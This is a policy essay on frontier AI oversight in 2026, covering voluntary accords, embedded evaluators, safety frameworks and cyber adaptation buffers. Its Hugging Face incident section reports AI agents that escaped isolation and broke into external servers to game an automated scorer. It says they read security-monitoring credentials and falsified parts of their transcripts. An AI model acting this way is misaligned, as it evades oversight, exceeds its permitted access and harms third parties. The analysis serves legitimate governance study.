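The administration has a voluntary agreement in place of a law. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company fixes the problems reported.

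By covering training, the accord improves on rules that begin at release. But it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so an audit could uncover a serious fault without the government learning of it.

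The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the administration announced on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and its board committee will "aim" to meet. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore about a month before the deadline for the standards they would audit against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

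### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators as the first step in a wider proposal to slow frontier development, and he urged governments to require the same of its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October 15 a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

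First access came about a month after it was promised. New York's law, by comparison, will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it.

METR published its first results on November 5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material mattered. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it. Employee-like access therefore lets outsiders learn almost as much as the company knows, though that may not be enough.

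In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Until a legislature passes such a law, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face incident

The events of May to July 2026 are a good test of these instruments because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has since described them and given their dates. The agents involved were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and the most active ones ran on the unreleased prototype.

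| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicate through an unauthorised channel and reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, which did not grasp the wider problem |
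| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI system | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and trace the attack to its own models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already described the attacker as an autonomous AI system when OpenAI got in touch on July 17. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer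 Willison, OpenAI finally realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

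OpenAI chose when to tell the public more. Three days after admitting its role, it promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out on August 26, but Forlini notes that it left out the specific instructions researchers had given the agents. By then, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its records, Axios reports.

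### Which instrument would have shown it sooner

Mandatory incident reporting might have given the state a month's warning of the break-in, but only under a broader definition of "incident" than California's. Suppose the law had covered any case in which a model reaches a network it is barred from, and OpenAI's team had noticed the first such case in the company's timeline on the day it happened, May 26. With a 15-day deadline, the state would have received a report by June 10. If the deadline had run from the June 27 alert instead, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline from that alert would have made the report due by June 30.

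The definition of a reportable event matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In June the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, and the people who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. If staff had had to judge whether an event raised the risk of catastrophe, they would probably have reported nothing. They can more easily recognise a breach of a plain rule, such as a ban on internet access, and reporting it would not depend on the dispute over whether the models had crossed one of OpenAI's own thresholds.

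An audit of OpenAI's controls could have helped even earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's product guardrails would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI ran the internal tests with weaker safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An auditor who compared how OpenAI monitored its tests and its products should have found this gap before any agent exploited it.

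Government testing would probably not have given a warning. AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and found that such models were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. But a test before release would not have included the prototype, and measuring what a model can do gives little indication of what it will do when a task proves impossible.

Published reports would also have helped little, since the leaders who approve them did not know about the problem. Members of the team that noticed it in May could have told a regulator, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they considered it an emergency.

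Embedded evaluators would have had the best chance of connecting the May observation with the June alert, provided that the company let them see both. They could still have missed the link, because finding it involves so much reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 long transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. Evaluators therefore need access to live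 alerts, and to logs that the models cannot alter.

The investigation also corrected OpenAI's original explanation, that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the motive. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded the earlier events in training and the company's plans to fix the problem.

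### Secrecy, independence and capacity

Companies object that wider access will leak trade secrets to competitors or show attackers their weaknesses. Attackers have also targeted evaluators. In 2026 they stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The usual reply to these concerns is to keep the details confidential. SB 53, whose text CounselStack reproduces, exempts the reports from public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. Evaluators can also publish a conclusion while withholding some of the evidence.

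That answers most of the objection, but redaction means readers have to take the most important evidence on trust. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate reason. A government could reduce the problem by giving a few cleared officials the right to read the full version. This would be much harder if the inspectors worked for a rival state.

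A second objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

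METR's report on the OpenAI incident further supports this concern. METR knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admits that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In METR's defence, it took no payment from OpenAI except computing credits, of which it used about $400,000 worth. It has also raised about $71 million in funding commitments and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. This is good evidence of honesty, but it does not give METR any power. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can dismiss METR. Legislation could change this by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting a regulator choose them.

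The remaining objection is that the agencies receiving the information may be slow to understand it. California's reports go to an emergency management office through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Even METR's specialists were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they saw at Anthropic, and an office without such specialists could easily take months to understand a report.

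Reporting has some value even if officials are slow to read the reports. A reporting duty makes a company look for problems and put a named account of them on record, and SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An agency can also require a standard form, so that a breach of containment appears as a ticked box rather than deep in a long document. It needs expert staff to assess what the form can't capture, and the companies could pay for them. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already funds itself mainly through fees on the national banks it supervises.

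## Deciding in advance what each threshold triggers

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which safeguards must follow if a model reaches a stated capability. People can agree to one even if they disagree about when that capability will arrive. A sceptic who thinks automated AI research is twenty years away gives up little by accepting a rule that takes effect only when a model can do it, and someone who expects it next year gets protection in time. Both have to trust the test, though, because the sceptic will worry about false alarms and the other person will worry that the test will miss the capability.

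Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that fixed requirements would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, that competitors would copy the idea, and that each threshold crossed would give governments a reason to act. It judged that the policy had largely achieved the first two aims, but that the thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks.

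### From the first policies to those of late 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories agreed to publish such policies, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies, for example, gave conditions only for halting deployment.

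| Framework in force | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular risk reports that cover some internal models; published safety goals; outside review in some cases | The implied promise to pause; the company's own commitment to security against theft by states; radiological and nuclear thresholds |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Stricter monitoring and isolation of training since August 2026, ahead of a promised revision | The ban on releasing any model above "medium" risk |
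| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Earlier tracking of some risks; stronger security against misuse | Neither of the two main changes loosens it |

Anthropic's revision is the most far-reaching. Anthropic used to imply that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to delaying development only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and Anthropic has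 not.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they had already doubted that it would really pause. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching limits that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) described the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version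 of the framework by early December.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds "tracked capability levels", which trigger a proportionate response when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's first policy also left a margin below the danger level, a sixfold buffer in its testing, but the company replaced it in October 2024 with informal estimates because it thought the science was too immature to justify a precise figure.

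### Writing a commitment

A complete commitment specifies the capability, the test for it, the alarm margin, the required safeguard, who decides, the deadline, and what happens if the safeguard is not ready. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point. Researchers at Western and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, developed the proposal from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. It sets out two thresholds for automated AI research and two safeguards for each.

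Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers, so turning them into a commitment means adding the missing parts. The capabilities and safeguards in the table are theirs, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Part | Automation threshold | Rapid-improvement threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Withdrawing AI agents would cost a developer more software research than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Within about a year, agents could reach catastrophic abilities using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from a handful of people with generic technical skills |
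| Test | Randomly chosen teams work without agents for a month | Agents try to improve smaller models with little human help, while outsiders measure the gain |
| Alarm | Agents make teams 1.25 times as productive | Agents produce a repeatable gain that extra compute does not explain |
| Safeguards | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains, tests and assures its models; tools detect agents that seriously misuse compute | The developer rapidly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks; security stops AI systems, insiders and well-resourced attackers from stealing critical software |
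| Who decides | The company's safety officer or an embedded evaluator; either can declare a crossing | A government testing institute |
| Deadline | Both safeguards pass their tests before the crossing | Security passes its test before the crossing; reports arrive within 72 hours of a finding |
| If not ready | Agents may not start training runs or edit safety code | The developer stops training more capable research agents |

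The automation threshold depends on how much a company's staff contribute to its output. If agents make a team *s* times as productive, withdrawing them reduces its output by a share 1 − 1/*s*. If laying off half the staff would halve output, the threshold is at *s* = 2. But researchers share a limited supply of compute, so losing half of them might cut output by only 30%, which would put the threshold at about *s* = 1.4. A company could dispute a crossing for months by arguing about this figure, so the commitment should fix it beforehand.

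The alarm in the table assumes a threshold of 2, a response that takes ten months, and a productivity gain (*s* minus 1) that doubles every five months. The gain is 1 at the threshold and 0.25 ten months earlier, so the alarm is at 1.25. METR's tentative estimate that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8 suggests the company has passed this alarm, and perhaps a threshold of 1.4. Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. On the same assumptions, an alarm two years ahead would have to go off when agents made teams about 4% more productive, which no trial could measure reliably. Companies therefore have to start this work without waiting for an alarm.

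Safeguards need tests too. Staff could test the tools that look for misuse of compute by secretly starting 60 unauthorised training runs. If the tools caught all 60, the company could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of similar runs. An AI system might be better than staff at hiding its runs, so testers should have a model start some of the test runs, with instructions to evade detection. To check the staff's understanding, an auditor could ask those responsible to explain a recent training run without help from AI, then compare their answers with the logs.

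The hardest safeguard is security against the most capable attackers, which Clymer and colleagues expect to take years of concerted effort. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND's judgement that RAND's highest security standard is not currently possible. If the rapid-improvement threshold came soon, a developer that had signed such a commitment would probably have to stop training stronger research agents.

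### What happened when models came close

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly protect against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure that the models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

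OpenAI also acted early, describing in June 2025 how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing as its models approached the High level for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In these cases, the trigger in practice was "we cannot rule it out." That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it worked for biology partly because the safeguards were affordable. But as Anthropic concedes, a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act.

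The next activation was more disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

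According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a November 10 amendment to its share prospectus that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to declare a crossing when it *expects* AI to double the pace of progress, and the filing relied on expected future models. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models' capabilities, measured by effective training compute, would normally grow ninefold in a year, they would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

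An expectation clause is a sensible early alarm, because the usual evidence arrives after the research that produced it. But this crossing had modest consequences. Anthropic's plan at the threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review, but not a pause. The promise to delay when well ahead applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, and the filing did not name any model. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

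### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches the High capability threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it requires them during development as well. OpenAI also promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

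After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, several critics argued that OpenAI's models had already reached this level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog. Johnson thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading of the framework, since they had worked alone for days and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw room for dispute, because one way to qualify as Critical is to find exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the rating.

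A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The critics' case is stronger here, because the agents planned and executed the attack without anyone telling them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that the target was not hardened or that the strategy was not novel. OpenAI never publicly rated the prototype that did most of the damage, and it later called Astra the first model to be rated Critical.

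OpenAI paused some training after the incident but continued smaller-scale training. This was much of what a Critical rating would have required. Because OpenAI was responding to the incident and not to a rating, outsiders could not check the pause against the conditions in the framework.

### How commitments fail

People usually notice vague wording after a model has done something alarming, when the company and its critics read the same sentence differently. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that this rating required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

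OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a similar problem. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one indicator is that progress between model generations runs five times faster than normal for "several months", but OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months count as "several". If it meant seven, nearly three years of ordinary progress would occur before the indicator was met. The critique proposes a halt once METR estimates that models can complete half of all tasks that take a person two months. An outsider could check this figure, but forecasters don't know what task length corresponds to fully automated research.

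A default rule limits the damage that vague wording can do. OpenAI now has one for its highest-priority monitoring alerts. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A company could likewise treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it shows by a fixed date that the model has not.

Competition has influenced revisions to these policies. Williams and Freund trace this through three versions of Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version let the company relax its limits in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed this whenever a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the third dropped the promise to pause. Revisions made close to a threshold crossing deserve particular attention. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from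 the attackers its security standard had to stop, arguing that misuse through its products was more likely than theft. In July 2026, it specified that the automated-research threshold does not count as crossed while progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

Still, Anthropic declared that threshold met four months later. The lighter consequences may have made this easier. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to make a declaration, since doing so could have forced very costly safeguards or a pause. In any such commitment, a heavier consequence makes the rule more protective but an honest declaration less likely, unless someone other than the developer decides whether the threshold has been met.

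Other commitments rely on safeguards that nobody has built, and the policies leave those safeguards undefined. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined for more than two years, hoping to fill them in later, and then restructured the policy before reaching them. OpenAI's Critical level required a standard that the company had yet to specify. Even when a safeguard exists, the company may not say how well it must work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that this and its other protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

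The remaining weakness is that outsiders often cannot confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its November decision, and METR could not disclose those it had seen. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, self-improvement was the only category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators. It can even be unclear who inside a company makes the assessment. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

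### The same rule in law

California's SB 53 falls between a voluntary commitment and a threshold set by law. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets each company choose its own thresholds.

| | Voluntary commitment | Law enforcing a company's own framework | Law that sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the threshold | The company | The company, on topics the law lists | A legislature or regulator |
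| Who can weaken it | The company, at any time | The company, if it publishes the change | The same public authority |
| Who decides on a crossing | The company | The company, though the state can sue | A regulator or an assessor it appoints |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation | In California, up to $1 million per violation | Fines, or an order to stop |
| Effect on competitors | None, unless they make the same promise | Each follows its own standard | All follow one standard within the jurisdiction |

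The Midas Project tested the middle course within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reports that it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this reading of its framework. The law turns such arguments over wording into legal questions, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* still contains practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise keeps its legal compliance documents apart from its voluntary policy. A state would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

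The EU's code of practice addresses one gap in company policies. METR notes that companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they have to write the next rule before they need it. Anthropic had dropped a comparable commitment in March 2025, when it stopped promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance.

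None of the Californian, New York or EU laws names a capability at which particular safeguards become compulsory. A law that did so would address Anthropic's main argument for dropping its commitment to pause, because competitors in the same jurisdiction would have to stop too, though competitors abroad would not unless their governments adopted the same rule. Anthropic says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case.

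Laws take longer to correct than company policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, partly because it kept finding problems with its definition of automated research. If a legislature had written the February definition into a statute, that definition would probably still be in force. A legislature could avoid this by putting the duty, the default and the penalty in the statute and letting a regulator revise the tests. The statute could also require a company that declares a threshold crossed to state, within a fixed number of days, which models the decision covers and which safeguards now apply.

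## Limiting access while defences are built

Some safeguards in company policies limit who can use a model after it crosses a capability threshold. These limits are usually temporary, since other developers reach the same ability later and some publish their models' weights. But defenders can use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a few expensive frontier models and its wide, cheap availability. In that time, software companies can repair the flaws that attackers would exploit, and health agencies can prepare for the pathogens that attackers might make.

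### Temporary buffers or permanent control

The policy researcher Helen Toner put forward this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

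Toner objects that although training the best model in the world becomes more expensive each year, reaching any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. A government can watch a few very large computing facilities to control the frontier, but to stop anyone from getting AI help with smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability that smaller and smaller machines can reach. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

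In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks a government could make such controls last. If it controlled chips and the best models, it could use those models to watch for developers who were catching up and to widen its own lead. Leicht does not welcome this, because it would concentrate power in the executive branch and the intelligence agencies. The two disagree about whether permanent control is feasible, but both think it would greatly reduce freedom.

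Toner acknowledges that buffers may not always be long enough. Some defences may be too hard to build in time, such as new security practices for every operator of critical infrastructure. A new technique could also suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If AI advances very quickly, defenders may face several dangers at once. For example, with an eight-month buffer and a new dangerous capability every four months, they would always be working on two.

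### How long a buffer lasts

Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on April 7, so the paper predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to run an equivalent by the end of the year. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

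Falling costs then bring a capability within reach of smaller groups. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, costs halve about every seven months, and a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years. This is a single old example, and the later price was a vendor's claim, so it gives only a rough idea of the speed.

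Policy can lengthen the buffer. Companies can catch up quickly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to the American lead. They think the lead could exceed two years if the United States also tightened export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protected model weights from theft and made data centres easier to build. Toner adds that better forecasting lets defenders start work before the capability exists, which has the same effect as a longer buffer.

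Even with a better model than the attackers have, defenders still have to put their defences in place. A hospital has to install software patches, and a vaccine has to be manufactured. Some people nevertheless argue that a better model is all defenders need. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, so by the time open-weight models reach a given level, frontier models should be about three times as capable. Toner thinks this advantage will help in some cases.

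### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Restricted access acts on the second step. During the buffer, society builds defences that act on the last three steps. The paper calls these interventions avoidance, defence and remedy.

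For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. Companies can *avoid* some of these attacks by making it harder to find their employees' contact details. They can *defend* against the rest with spam filters and staff training. If a password is stolen anyway, insurance can *remedy* part of the loss.

The table applies the scheme to cyber and biological dangers, two of those that thresholds cover. The cyber entries mostly follow Bernardi and colleagues, and the biological entries classify proposals from Toner and from Fist and colleagues.

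| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders sooner; prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for DNA; restrict the most dangerous pathogen data |
| Defend | Repair software; share information about threats | Clean the air in buildings; develop vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy | Keep backup systems and rapid repair plans; compensate victims | Detect outbreaks early; stockpile respirators; keep factories ready to make treatments |

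These measures do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used, so they still work after access controls fail. They can take a long time, though. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving contributed, but cars had been common for decades by then.

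### What share of systems defenders can repair in time

A simple model shows how much a buffer protects against cyberattacks. Suppose the buffer lasts *B* months, that finding a flaw and releasing a fix takes *p* months, and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix every *h* months. When the capability spreads, the share of systems still vulnerable is 2^(−(B − p)/h).

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so *h* is about 2.9 months. Three months is a reasonable guess for *p*, because researchers conventionally give software makers 90 days before they publish a flaw. An eight-month buffer then gives owners five months to install the fix, and 30% of systems are still vulnerable at the end.

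That result assumes that every owner eventually installs the fix. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. If owners repaired all flaws at the 87-day rate and new ones appeared steadily, only about half would be that old. Some flaws evidently stay open far longer than the median suggests, so the last column of the table assumes that a fifth of systems never receive the fix and that the rest receive it quickly enough to keep the median at 87 days.

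| Buffer | Still vulnerable if a fix exists from the start | Still vulnerable if a fix takes three months | The same, if a fifth of systems never receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38% | 78% | 77% |
| 8 months | 14% | 30% | 34% |
| 12 months | 5% | 11% | 24% |
| 24 months | Under 1% | Under 1% | 20% |

Extending the buffer from four months to eight is very valuable in every column, but extending it from 12 months to 24 achieves little in the last column, because nobody maintains the remaining systems. Owners would have to replace or disconnect them, so a government that wants a longer buffer should plan for that work as well as patching.

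Releasing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is. Pogorelec (2026), citing figures from the security firm Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, reports that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. At the 87-day rate, about 95% of systems would still be vulnerable after a week. Once defenders have a backlog of known flaws, installing fixes faster therefore helps more than finding flaws faster.

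More ambitious repairs would take longer than any likely buffer. Fist and colleagues support a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. They also support a project that would, before 2030, translate critical open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors. Both efforts would be most useful if they began well before the next threshold.

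### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, the largest test of an adaptation buffer so far, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

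Anthropic later widened access without letting most users work directly with the model. Fable, the general release, blocks most cyber work. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is safer because these customers cannot ask the model to write an attack.

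Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of direct access that the company created in October for vetted security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the programme, and 46 tasks at the defensive level. They blocked none at the level for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Protection against misuse at that level therefore depends largely on how well Anthropic vets its customers.

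Blocking also hinders ordinary users, although this problem seems to be shrinking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, The Hacker News reports, and the company's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check and fix flaws as quickly as the model found them. At that point, 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to maintainers had patches. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

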